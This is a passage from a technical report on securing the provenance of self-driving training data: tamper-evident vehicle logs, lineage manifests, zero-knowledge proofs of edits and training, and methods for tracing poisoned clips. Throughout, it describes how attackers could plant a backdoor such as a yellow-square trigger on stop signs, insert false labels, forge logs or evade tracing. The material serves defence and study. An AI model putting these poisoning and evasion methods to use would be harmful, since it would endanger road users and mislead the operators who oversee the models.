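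At the end of a drive, the car writes a closing record to mark the proper end of the log and erases its current key. An attacker can't cut the log short and forge a closing record at the earlier point, because the key for that point no longer exists. If the closing record is missing, the operator can't tell whether the cause was an attack, a flat battery or a crash. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine registers each new log with the server before the log starts, so that no one can delete the entire log and claim it never existed.

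They also suggest that machines record each other's chain values. Robotaxis parked at the same depot could do this every night. Anyone who wanted to rewrite one car's log from last week would then also have to rewrite the logs of the cars it exchanged values with.

Ma and Tsudik's own solution replaces the separate tags with a single one that covers the whole log:

μᵢ = H(μᵢ₋₁ ∥ MAC_Aᵢ(Lᵢ))

Here Lᵢ is the new entry. The car keeps only the latest μ, so an attacker who wants to drop the last hundred entries would need the μ from a hundred entries ago, which the car has erased. But checking a single clip requires working through the log from its first entry, and one damaged entry makes the tag useless for all the others. A version with digital signatures lets outsiders check the log too. *EmLog* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017) reports that Hartung later found ways to recover the secret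 keys from two variants of this approach, which makes them unsuitable for a new vehicle.

### Unchanged entries and missing ones

Integrity means that nobody has changed what the car recorded, and completeness means that the car recorded everything it was supposed to. The counters and commitments above show that nobody removed an entry after the car wrote it, but not that the car wrote every entry it should have.

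An upload can be incomplete even if the log is not. Suppose the car made 12 clips of stop signs in a day and its owner sends only the 11 in which the car rolled through without stopping. Each clip has a valid proof. Crosby and Wallach have an answer to this in what they call Merkle aggregation, which adds information about the entries to the tree. For a fleet, each leaf could carry a 1 if it starts a stop-sign clip and a 0 otherwise, and each parent could include the totals of its two branches:

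parent = H(left ∥ n_left ∥ right ∥ n_right)

The signed root then commits the car to a total of 12. The server can request every branch with a total above zero and will detect that one clip is missing. The same method lets a car delete old footage under agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else.

But the car's software still determines which leaves carry a 1. If the owner has modified the trigger classifier so that it never recognises a proper stop, the log will be complete and correctly signed, with a total of 11. Logging the classifier's score for every frame would help if the modification came after the scoring, but not if the scores are false. A frame that never reaches the logging component leaves no trace unless the camera numbers its frames and the component records the numbers.

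An owner can keep data out of the log without attacking the software, by covering the camera, withdrawing consent for an afternoon, or taking a route that avoids a particular junction. Tamper-evident logging doesn't detect these omissions. Gaps also have innocent causes, such as full storage or a loose connector, so an operator would do better to compare how often gaps occur in each car than to treat every gap as evidence of tampering.

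Records held by another party can show whether a particular log entry once existed. *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) describes a scheme in which two devices that interact can each obtain a receipt proving that the other logged the interaction. A roadside unit that exchanged messages with the car could hold such a receipt, and it would remain valid even if the car's entire log disappeared.

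### What logging costs

Shepherd and colleagues come closest to a vehicle test. Their system runs in a TEE on a HiKey development board with 2 gigabytes of memory and eight ARM Cortex-A53 cores at 1.2 gigahertz, which is much less powerful than the computer in a self-driving car. Its slowest rate was still somewhat above the 330 frames a second that a car with 11 cameras would produce.

| System | Hardware | Entries per second | Space |
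|---|---|---|---|
| Shepherd and colleagues | HiKey board, eight cores at 1.2 GHz | 430 to 625 | About five times the unprotected log |
| Crosby and Wallach | One processor core | 1,750, or 10,500 with signing done elsewhere | 3 KB for a proof from 80 million events |
| Koisser and Sadeghi | Server with a 64-core AMD EPYC 7742 | 718,703 | 8,240 bytes per device per hour |

The fivefold increase in storage is so large because Shepherd and colleagues logged short lines of text, averaging roughly 100 to 165 characters. Adding even a few hundred bytes to a video frame would hardly increase its size.

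On the test board, a MAC took 0.056 milliseconds and an ECDSA signature took 20 milliseconds. Signing each of the 330 frames that a car with 11 cameras produces per second would take 6.6 seconds, so the system groups entries into blocks and signs once per block. Encrypting and storing a block of 100 entries took another 116 milliseconds. Holding more blocks in memory before storing them is faster, but a power cut erases them. The car could lose the last 15 seconds before a crash if it held 50 such blocks, compared with about a third of a second if it held one.

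The paper describes its system as resistant to truncation because few entries wait in memory. This seems generous, since the finished blocks are ordinary files on flash storage that the main operating system controls. A footnote acknowledges that preventing deletion generally requires write-once storage. If an attacker removes the newest files, the older ones should still verify, so a car would also need a counter or commitments to a server to detect the deletion.

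Koisser and Sadeghi put most of the work on a server, which they call a log notary. Each device sends only the hash and time of an entry, so the notary never sees the video. It builds a tree for each hour, with every entry placed according to its time in milliseconds. When the hour ends, it keeps the root and a 16-bit check value for each of 4,096 slices of the hour, then discards the rest. The root reveals any later change, and the check values narrow it down to a slice of less than a second. (A forger has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching a slice's check value, since the notary keeps secret which bits it stores, but the root would still be wrong.)

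The device links its unsent entries in a hash chain, erases the old values and sends the final value when the hour ends, so truncation can be detected there as well. It computes only two hashes per entry. If all 10,000 cars in the fleet were driving at once with 11 cameras each, they would produce 3.3 million entries a second, which would require five of the servers used in the test. Logging one entry per camera per second would reduce this to 110,000, which a single server could handle. The whole fleet would need about 0.7 terabytes of storage a year, even if the cars never stopped.

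All these systems leave a short delay between making an entry and protecting it. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) notes that existing systems for company computers protect their logs in batches, often after tens of seconds. An attacker who gets in during that time can erase the record of how they did it. In a car, a 20-second delay would leave an entire clip unprotected. The *HARDLOG* design sends entries to a separate audit device that accepts new entries but doesn't let the computer rewrite old ones. Securing an entry still takes 15 milliseconds in the worst case, and a simple attack can alter a log in about 5. For video, 15 milliseconds is less than half the time between two frames, so the remaining exposure matters more for records of the break-in than for the footage.

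### The time and place of a recording

A hash chain or tree fixes the order of the frames but not their dates. If an owner sets the car's clock back by a week before a drive, the log will be consistent but have the wrong times. If they set it back during the drive, the times jump backwards between entries, which is easy to spot. The car can also log the number of times it has started and the time since the last start, both from hardware that the owner can't reset. These values reveal a changed clock but don't supply the correct date.

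To show when an entry was logged, the car needs a time from an outside source. The server can send a signed statement of the current time, which the car can add to its log. Suppose a statement from 9:00 becomes entry 1,000, and at 9:30 the server receives a root that covers entries up to 55,000. The car must have logged the entries after 1,000 during that half hour. At 30 frames a second, entry 28,000 should date from about 9:15. Old footage replayed to the car would also get the new date, unless the camera link is protected.

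Satellite navigation could provide both time and position, but ordinary civilian signals carry no proof of origin, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate them. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo system has addressed this with Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Each satellite broadcasts its navigation message with a message authentication code (MAC) and reveals the key afterwards, normally about 30 seconds later. The receiver stores the message and checks the MAC once the key arrives, by which time it is too late for a forger to use the key.

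The keys form a hash chain as well, but the satellites use it in the opposite direction from the car:

Kᵢ₋₁ = H(Kᵢ)

Anyone who has the current key can calculate the earlier ones and trace them back to a key that Galileo has signed, but can't calculate the next one. That gives Galileo the secrecy it needs for future keys, but the car's log needs to keep its past keys secret.

The method only works if the receiver's clock is already roughly right. If the owner has set that clock back an hour, they can forge messages with keys that Galileo published an hour ago, and the receiver will accept them. A receiver that relies on OSNMA for the time therefore needs a rough time from another source first.

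Replayed signals are a problem even with a correct clock. The receiver calculates its distance from each satellite using the signal's travel time, ρ = c(t_received − t_sent), and then corrects for the error in its own clock. OSNMA protects the content of the message but not its arrival time, and delaying one satellite's signal by a microsecond adds 300 metres to the measured distance. An attacker can also pick up genuine signals and rebroadcast them almost immediately with their tags intact, and the receiver will calculate the position of the attacker's antenna. If the receiver doesn't sign its output, an owner who controls the vehicle's computer can change the calculated position without needing a transmitter.

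### Recorders required by law

Regulators already require some vehicles to keep records that are hard to alter, but these records are meant for working out what happened in a crash and who was driving, not for training.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorways under certain conditions. It requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records the date and time whenever the driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre, and whenever the car detects a collision. The regulation requires adequate protection against manipulation, such as erasure, but leaves the method to the manufacturer. It treats 2,500 time-stamped entries as equivalent to six months of use. A camera log with one entry per frame, at 30 frames per second, would reach that number in about 83 seconds.

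UN Regulation No. 160 covers event data recorders, which store what a car was doing just before and during a crash. Triggers include an airbag firing and a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. In its original version, the regulation requires five seconds of speed, accelerator and brake data from before the crash, but it doesn't require video.

China's GB 44497-2024, a mandatory national standard that took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to vehicles with automated driving systems. It covers more than the UN's DSSAD, including the vehicle's motion, the state of the driving system and information about the surroundings and the driver.

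The UN's planned regulation on automated driving systems would extend recording requirements beyond lane keeping. The responsible working group sent a draft to the UN's vehicle regulation forum, WP.29, for a vote in June 2026. Regulations under the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement take effect no sooner than about six months after the UN notifies the participating countries, so this one could not have been in force by October 2026. A parallel text under the 1998 agreement, which the United States and China have joined, only requires countries to begin their own rule-making.

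A carmaker can comply with all of these requirements and still have an unprotected training log, because none of the recorders has to hash the camera frames and an ordinary stop at a stop sign would not trigger a crash recorder. Privacy rules also conflict with provenance tracking. EU law requires crash recorders to protect their data against manipulation but forbids them from storing anything that would identify the individual car, and an operator tracing a poisoned clip needs to know which car it came from.

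## Lineage records from upload to trained model

The clip of the stop sign reaches the operator's server with a valid signature from car 4,217. Engineers might then crop the sky off each frame, shrink the picture to the network's input size, keep every third frame and compress the result again. These edits are legitimate, but after any of them the car's signature no longer matches the file.

If blurring changes one pixel value from 118 to 119, about half of the 256 bits in the clip's SHA-256 hash flip, and the signature check fails just as it would for a pasted yellow square. Some signatures tolerate one kind of edit. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) describes one that survives cropping, but it doesn't cover scaling, compression or blurring, and a training clip may go through all of these. The operator therefore needs evidence for each change, linked into a lineage record that runs from the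 upload to the trained model.

### Signing the input and the output

The simplest evidence is a manifest signed by the program that makes the edit:

σ = Sign_E(H(x) ∥ H(y) ∥ T)

Here x is the file before the edit, y is the file after it, and T describes the edit and its settings, such as "crop to 1280 by 720". E is the program's private key. An engineer who has y can look up its manifest, find the hash of x, and check that hash against the car's signature. C2PA manifests work in much the same way.

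The signature shows only that someone with the key claimed y came from x. *HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026) objects that every editing program then has to keep a signing key safe, which is hard to guarantee for open-source or consumer software. A fleet operator can keep the key on its own servers, but an employee who controls the conversion program could still paste in the yellow square and sign the result as a crop.

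If the operator keeps x, an auditor can repeat the crop and compare hashes, as a FrameProv viewer would. This requires software that gives identical output on every run, so the operator should record its exact version and settings. The operator may have to delete x if it shows unmasked faces, and the auditor then can't repeat the crop.

### Running the edit in attested hardware

*Vronicle* (Liu, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2021) moved the editing into SGX enclaves, Intel's version of a TEE, on a cloud server. Attestation then shows which program made the edit, even if the server's owner is dishonest.

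Liu and colleagues gave each of their six filters its own enclave and added one for decoding and one for encoding, so a recipient needs only eight approved measurements. A single enclave containing all the filters would need a different program, with a different measurement, for each of the 1,956 ways to choose one or more filters and put them in order.

The decoder checks the camera's signature, splits the video into numbered frames and signs each one. Each filter checks the previous enclave's signature, edits the frame, adds its own measurement to the record and signs again. The encoder does not produce a video until it has all the frames, so nobody can drop the 90 frames in which the car stands at the line. The recipient checks the last signature and the attestation reports, and relies on the enclaves' code for the earlier checks. The signed record also includes the frame rate. Otherwise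 an attacker could halve it and make the car appear to approach the junction at half its real speed.

Uploading and processing a 10-second video at 1280 by 720 took about 44 seconds. Liu and colleagues found that the time grows linearly with the size and number of frames, so the 20-second clip at 8 megapixels would take roughly 12 minutes on the same eight-core server. The protection added 55% to the processing time with two filters and 223% with six, compared with an ordinary program.

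The design does not cover physical attacks such as WireTap, which is a serious gap if the server is in the operator's own data centre and the attacker works there. An approved filter can also do harm, for example if a blur meant for faces is applied to a stop sign. The record contains each filter's settings, but someone has to decide which settings are acceptable.

### Proving an edit without showing the original

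A zero-knowledge proof convinces a recipient that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Greiner and colleagues use one to prove that

I_T = T(I) and Vrfy(vk, I, σ) = 1

The recipient sees the edited picture I_T, the edit T and the camera's public key vk. The original picture I and its signature σ stay hidden. The recipient has to trust the camera, but not the editor or the editor's computer.

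Many edits have the form I_T = A·I + e, where I is the original image, I_T is the edited image, the matrix A selects or mixes pixels, and e adds fixed values. Suppose a row of four pixels is (12, 200, 35, 90) and the second belongs to a face. To mask the face in white, the edit uses A to set the second pixel to zero and keep the others, then adds e = (0, 255, 0, 0), which gives (12, 255, 35, 90). Two such edits in succession also have this form, so a single proof can cover a crop followed by a conversion to grey.

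For the conversion to grey, e contains the rounding error at each pixel. A recipient who has those errors may be able to reconstruct much of the original image. VerITAS, an earlier system by Datta, Chen and Boneh, reveals the errors, but Greiner and colleagues hide them and prove only that they are small.

The camera also has to use a suitable hash. Proving that a 90-megabyte picture has a given SHA-256 hash would take too much computation, so both systems use a linear hash, y = B·x modulo a prime, where B is a fixed public matrix. This hash is secure only when the input values are small, so the proof has to show that every pixel value lies between 0 and 255. An operator who might want such proofs later would have to order cameras that sign this hash from the start.

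Edits to video are harder to prove than edits to photographs because video compression discards information. The recipient can't recover the exact edited frames, so the editor has to prove the compression as well. *Eva*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, avoids part of that work by taking as given some of the encoder's intermediate results, which the recipient can read from the compressed file. The system processes a few small blocks of pixels at a time and folds them into a running proof, so memory use stays constant as the video gets longer.

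| System | Test | Proving time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoProof | Picture of 128 by 128 pixels | 11 minutes | Not given |
| VerITAS | 30-megapixel picture, conversion to grey, signature proved for one colour channel | 14 minutes | 75 to 120 GB |
| *HyperVerITAS* | 33-megapixel picture, crop | 6.6 minutes on a laptop | 27 GB |
| *Eva* | One minute of compressed video at 1280 by 720 | 2.5 hours on a desktop | 10 GB, then 50 to 60 GB to shorten the proof |

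Checking a proof takes much less computation than making one. *VIMz*, another system for photographs, produces proofs of under 11 kilobytes that take less than a second to verify. Making them requires at most 10 gigabytes of memory. *Eva*'s proof is 448 bytes long.

At *Eva*'s speed of 5.5 microseconds a pixel, the 20-second clip would take more than seven hours. A later version needs 2.6 microseconds a pixel, or about 3.5 hours for the clip, but 100,000 clips would still take 1,000 desktop computers two weeks. *zk-Cinema* (Frolov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also writes video edits as matrix multiplications, and describes its performance as competitive with earlier work.

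These proofs seem worth the effort for a few clips that an outsider has to judge without seeing the original, for instance when a carmaker gives a court a masked recording of a crash. For everyday training data, a manifest or an attested edit is more realistic.

### VAMP's manifests, graph and ledger

Video editing is only one of the steps between upload and training. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes VAMP, a Microsoft Research system that extends manifests to everything used to make a model. VAMP adapts AMP, an earlier system for authenticating news media.

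In VAMP, every dataset, program and trained model has a manifest containing an identifier and one or more hashes. If an item was made from other items, its manifest also contains pointers to their manifests. The creator signs the manifest with a certified key. The manifest can be stored inside the file, beside it or in a database. Before training, the model's creator checks the signatures and hashes of the data, labels and software, and after training signs a manifest for the new model.

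A single hash over the whole file is enough for source code or a small dataset. But if a file of 80,000 clips takes up 1.6 terabytes, the training program would have to read all of it before it could confirm anything. VAMP can divide a large file into chunks and hash each one, so that several computers can check different chunks at once and a mismatch shows which chunk is damaged.

It can also hash each minibatch, the small group of examples that a model processes in one training step. This lets the program check the data repeatedly during training, but the dataset's creator has to calculate separate hashes for each minibatch size, and engineers often try several. One hash per clip would be simpler for driving data, because the program could check each clip individually whatever the minibatch size.

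The pointers form a directed graph without cycles. A fine-tuned model points to the pretrained model it started from, and a model trained on two datasets points to both. VAMP also has a looser link, the facsimile, for objects that their creator considers equivalent or related, such as a dataset and the training and test sets taken from it.

A carmaker can publish its manifests to a distributed ledger, a record kept by several computers that run in TEEs. It could also publish only their hashes to keep the contents private. The ledger returns a receipt and preserves the order of publication, so an employee who replaces a dataset in June can't place the new manifest ahead of one that the ledger received in May.

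### When the attacker works inside the system

VAMP's threat model says the whole computing infrastructure, including the operating systems, the manifest database and the software tools, is "assumed to be secure". Stokes and colleagues call this assumption reasonable because security is the main consideration in designing and running VAMP, whereas people copy public datasets widely with little more than a hash on a website to authenticate them.

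VAMP protects a developer who downloads a dataset after someone has tampered with it, but it doesn't help much against an insider. An employee with access to the labelling tool can change "stop sign" to "speed limit" before the tool hashes the labels, and VAMP will then protect the false label from any later change. A labelling contractor can enter a false label and sign it with a valid key, and every check will succeed.

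The record does show who signed the label, provided that each labeller, like each car, has a separate key. Keys can't reveal that a label is wrong, so a second person, preferably from another firm, has to relabel some of the clips. If that person relabels a random 5% and the attacker needs 50 false labels, the chance that at least one of them gets a second look is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. (One disagreement may look like an honest mistake, so the operator should compare error rates between labellers as well.)

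An administrator who controls the signing keys can sign a false manifest for every step. The ledger limits this attack to new entries because it keeps the old manifests for comparison. Storing the keys in a hardware security module (HSM) and requiring two people to approve each dataset would make it harder for an administrator to act alone.

### The stop-sign clip in a lineage graph

Suppose the operator turns the clip into a smaller training copy, has a model label it and sends those labels to a contractor for checking. The resulting graph has six nodes:

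| Node | Object | Signed by | Made from | Mark if this node is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Uploaded clip, 600 frames | Car 4,217 | Camera frames | B, C, D, E, F |
| B | Training copy, 200 smaller frames | Conversion program | A | C, D, E, F |
| C | Machine labels | Labelling service, using model version 7 | B | D, E, F |
| D | Checked labels | Labeller 31 | B, C | E, F |
| E | Dataset of 80,000 clips | Dataset team | B, D and their equivalents for other clips | F |
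| F | Driving model | Training servers | E and the training code | Every model made from F |

If an engineer discovers that a node is bad, the operator marks everything reachable from it by following the arrows forward. Someone then needs to review each marked object, which may be unaffected. For example, one false clip out of 80,000 may have had no effect on F.

The operator needs a separate search to find nodes by the person or program that signed them. If labeller 31 took bribes, D is bad but A, B and C may be fine, and another person can relabel the clip. The operator also has to find every other label that labeller 31 signed, and no path from D leads to these because they belong to different clips. A fault in version 7 of the labelling model is worse, because that version may have labelled all 80,000 clips. The labelling model should therefore have its own node and ancestors, including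 its training data.

A label's signature should cover more than the words "stop sign":

σ = Sign_L(H(B) ∥ label ∥ G)

L is the labeller's private key, H(B) is the hash of the training copy, and G is the version of the labelling instructions. If the signature left out H(B), someone could swap the labels of two clips before the dataset team signed E, and both signatures would remain valid. G helps distinguish a dishonest label from one that follows outdated instructions.

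The record should also state whether labeller 31 saw the machine's suggestion before deciding. People who check suggestions tend to accept them, so D confirms C less strongly than a label made from scratch would. If the labeller never saw C, the record shouldn't link C to D, and D wouldn't need to be marked if the labelling model had a fault.

Once F is running in the cars, it helps choose the next training clips, because the trigger classifier in the Tesla patent takes its input from the driving network. A fault in F could therefore change which clips enter next month's dataset without altering any frame. If the operator records this influence like any other link in the graph, nearly every object will descend from every earlier model within a few releases, and one mark will spread to nearly everything. It makes sense to record "made from" and "chosen by" as different links, mark descendants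 automatically along the first kind, and review only a sample along the second.

### Tying a model to its dataset

Nobody can extract a list of training clips from a finished model, so the link from E to F needs records made before and during training. The operator can first build a Merkle tree over the clips and labels and publish its root, which commits the operator to that dataset. The training program hashes each clip as it loads it and stops if the hash doesn't match the tree. When training ends, the servers sign the root together with hashes of the training code, the settings and the finished weights.

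Software companies already use formats for this kind of record. With in-toto, a project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever completes a step signs the hashes of its input and output files, and a checker confirms that the output of one step is the input of the next. The plan can also require two people to carry out a step separately and get the same result.

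SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well software build systems protect such records. Build level 1 requires that a record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 also requires that service to keep its signing key away from the code it runs. If a training system met level 3, an engineer could not forge the record by adding a few lines to the training script.

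Model signing covers the last step, from the training servers to the car. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. A car can check the signature before installing the model, which confirms who released the weights and that nobody has changed them since. The signature provides no information about the training data unless the manifest also refers to E.

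### Testing whether the operator used the stated data

An insider who controls the training servers can still commit to a clean dataset, train on that dataset plus 50 poisoned clips, and sign a record that lists only the clean data. The most direct check is to train the model again and compare the weights, but this would double the training cost, and even two runs on the same data end with different weights because of small differences in hardware calculations.

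Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a cheaper test. The developer gives an auditor the training data, the code and the model weights saved at regular points during training. The auditor picks a few segments, starts from the saved weights Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the data listed for that segment and compares the result Ŵᵢ with the developer's Wᵢ:

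‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖) < ε

The left side is the difference between the two results relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. The limit ε allows for hardware noise.

A second test is cheap enough to run on every segment. It relies on models fitting an example unusually well just after they have trained on it. For an example d and weights W, the auditor calculates

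M(d, W) = average error on unseen examples − error on d

If the developer used d in segment i, M should jump between Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ. If many of the examples listed for a segment show no such jump, that suggests the developer skipped them. Choi and colleagues observed the effect in GPT-2 and the Pythia family of language models, but they didn't test driving models.

A dishonest developer could also invent a training history that begins with the finished weights and so requires no training. The developer therefore has to commit to the random starting weights and the order of the data in advance.

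The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. Choi and colleagues state that their methods are not provably robust, and that a test using so little computation will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples. A targeted attack can be that small, since the 50 poisoned clips are only 0.06% of 80,000. The test is better suited to detecting whether a developer left out or replaced a large part of the data. The auditor also needs access to the data and the weights, which a carmaker might give only to a firm under contract.

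A zero-knowledge proof of training would close both gaps. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to models built from decision trees, sets three requirements: an honest developer can always produce a valid proof, anyone who produces one must have a dataset that yields the model through the stated training method, and the proof reveals nothing about the dataset or model beyond the commitments. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), ZkAudit also lets auditors ask questions about the committed data later and receive proven answers. A fleet auditor might ask how many clips came from car 4,217.

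The obstacle is the time it takes to generate proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image network. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a newer system, VeriLoRA, takes 122 to 249 seconds per step to prove the fine-tuning of language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A run of 100,000 such steps would need 141 to 288 days of proving on one graphics processor. *zkLLMPoT*'s own method certifies the outcome of training instead of each step, with a proving time of 41 to 59 seconds. None of these figures is for a driving model trained on video.

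Even a proof that required little computation would not stop the labelling contractor's attack, because the dataset the operator commits to includes the false labels.

### What official guidance asks for

In May 2025 the US agencies NSA, CISA and the FBI, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *AI Data Security*, a guide to protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. It advises organisations to track where data came from and to keep a signed, append-only record of changes. It also recommends using hashes to check data in storage and in transit, and signing approved revisions with algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. These recommendations are close to VAMP's design. The guidance is voluntary and leaves the choice of tools to the organisation.

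The EU's AI Act is binding but less specific about methods. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires developers to manage how they collect, label and clean training data, and to consider the data's origin. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically while it operates. These logs can help investigate a failure, but they don't record the training data's lineage. Article 15 calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate. None of these articles requires hashes or signed manifests, so careful written documentation might satisfy Article 10 without letting anyone detect a changed label.

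These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Even then, these articles don't apply to most cars. For vehicles that need EU type approval, the Act leaves the details to future vehicle regulations, which must take into account its requirements for high-risk systems. Carmakers will therefore have to follow the type-approval rules to learn what records they must keep.

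## Tracing and removing data from a bad source

Suppose a test car running the new driving model fails to stop at a stop sign with a yellow square on it, and the engineers suspect poisoning. The lineage record lists the 80,000 clips used to train the model, with the car, software release and labeller for each. The engineers can use it to sort the clips by origin, which helps because an attacker usually controls only a few of the sources. The record can't show which clips caused the model to ignore the sign.

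### Training with and without each source

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, use this kind of sorting as a filter. The operator chooses one field of the record, such as the device number or firmware version, and groups the untrusted data U by it. For each group Dᵢ, the operator trains one model on all of U and another on U without Dᵢ, then tests both on a small set of trusted data. If A(X) is the accuracy on the trusted data of a model trained on X, the operator drops the group when

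A(U without Dᵢ) > A(U)

An earlier method, Reject on Negative Impact, tests data points individually. One point often has too little effect to measure, and the method needs at least one training run per point. Testing whole groups produces a larger effect and takes fewer runs.

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the filter on support vector machines, simple models that draw a boundary between two classes. In the first test, ten honest devices and two compromised ones supplied artificial data with two features per point, and 200 points were poisonous. Without a defence, the attack lowered accuracy by about 20%. The filter needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and with 280 the resulting model performed nearly as well as one trained only on clean data. In the second test, the model classified handwritten digits as fours or zeros, and 90 trusted points were enough for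 a large improvement.

The filter can also lower accuracy. With 50 points per device and a tenth of the devices compromised, accuracy was 85.8% without a defence and 83.4% with the filter. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest that wrongly dropping a large honest group hurts accuracy. With 100 points per device, the filter stopped helping once half the devices were compromised, though it sometimes still helped when the groups were smaller.

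Baracaldo and colleagues also propose a version for operators with no trusted data. It sets aside half of each source's data for evaluation, but excludes a source's own data when testing that source. In a small simulation, removing the poisoned points from only the training data appeared to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, because those still in the evaluation data now counted as errors. Removing those too raised accuracy to 93%. They left a fuller evaluation of this version to later work.

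The method's most serious limitation for a fleet is that it assumes the attacker wants to lower overall accuracy. The yellow-square backdoor hardly affects accuracy on ordinary clips, so the comparison would miss it. After the test car's failure, however, the engineers know the likely trigger and can add correctly labeled photographs of stop signs with yellow squares to the trusted data. This makes the filter much more useful than it was before the failure.

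Colluding cars are another problem. If 25 cars supply the same poisoned data, removing one car's data leaves that of the other 24, and the model may behave just as badly. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that sources are independent and did not test collusion.

Testing 10,000 cars separately would take 10,000 training runs, each measuring the effect of about eight clips. Starting with larger groups makes more sense, such as all the cars one workshop serviced or all the clips one labeller checked. If a group of 200 cars looks bad and only one car is responsible, repeatedly halving the group would find it in about eight more rounds, provided its effect is large enough to measure.

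### Working back from one wrong decision

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start from the failure itself. Their method needs the input that the model got wrong, the wrong answer, the model and all its training data. It first estimates how each training example affected the model's final layer, and divides the examples into two clusters with similar effects. It then makes the model approximately forget one cluster and shows it the failed input again. The cluster counts as innocent if

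ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

Here x is the failed input, y is the wrong answer, F is the original model and F⁻ is the model after forgetting. The loss ℓ is low when the model is confident in y. The model loses confidence in the wrong answer when it forgets the poison, but stays at least as confident when it forgets innocent examples. In one attack, the loss started at 0.09, fell to 0.02 after the model forgot an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 after it forgot a poisoned one. The method rules out the innocent cluster, divides the rest again and repeats this until it can rule out no more.

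Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method flags. Shan and colleagues averaged both over 1,000 failures per attack:

| Attack | Data | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square and false label | CIFAR-10, small photographs | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Yellow square and false label | ImageNet, 1.28 million photographs | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
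| Optimised trigger and false label | VGGFace, 2.6 million faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Real glasses on a person's face and false label | 762 photographs | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Slight changes to photographs, correct labels | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Trigger hidden in malware, correct labels | 600,000 program files | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

In the first row, 5,000 of the 50,000 photographs were poisoned. The method found about 4,945 of them and wrongly flagged about 25 others. The test with glasses most closely resembles putting a real sticker on a real sign. Removing the poisoned photographs that the method missed in that test reduced the attack's success by only 0.08%.

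Shan and colleagues also tried to evade their own method. In one attempt, they added 10,000 harmless images to make clean and poisoned data harder to tell apart. Precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, a larger drop than the 4% maximum given in their summary, but the attack then worked only 21% of the time.

None of these tests involved a driving model, and a fleet's data may be harder to trace. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) found that the method works less well when some classes have far more examples than others. Fleet data are like this, with many ordinary junctions and few rare scenes.

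Jia and colleagues designed their own method, FLForensics, for federated learning. The server saves the model and the devices' changes to it in some training rounds. After a failure, it gives device i the score

sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾

where wₜ is the model in round t, gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the device's change and αₜ is the learning rate. A high score means that the device pushed the model towards the wrong answer. An honest device with many real speed limit signs can also score highly, so the server calculates a second score with a random input in place of x. Such a device scores highly on both, while a malicious one scores highly on the first but low on the second. Jia and colleagues presented the method at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

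The server can calculate these scores only if it saved the changes during training. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that developers of code-completion models don't keep such records, which rules out tracing methods of this kind. An operator therefore has to decide what to save before any sign of an attack.

Other recent methods can find poison that makes up a smaller share of the data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that found nearly all the poisoned examples when they made up 5% of a language model's fine-tuning data. Methods based only on gradients did poorly in that test because the clean and poisoned texts were so similar. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect retrieval on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. Neither result shows that tracing would work for 50 poisoned clips out of 80,000, or about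 0.06% of the data.

All these methods produce a list of suspicious clips or devices, and the lineage record helps show what they have in common. If 46 of 50 flagged clips came from cars that visited the same workshop, the operator should investigate the workshop before blaming the owners. The cars may also have driven past the same staged scene and recorded it accurately. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft a failure that leads the method to identify an innocent supplier as the source, so they want a person to confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

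### Removing a car's data

Suppose the evidence suggests that car 4,217 supplied bad data. The operator revokes the car's key, lists every clip it signed and follows the lineage graph to every dataset and model made from those clips. The fleet may already be running one of those models, so the operator should first send the cars the newest release that doesn't depend on the suspect clips, if that release is still safe to use.

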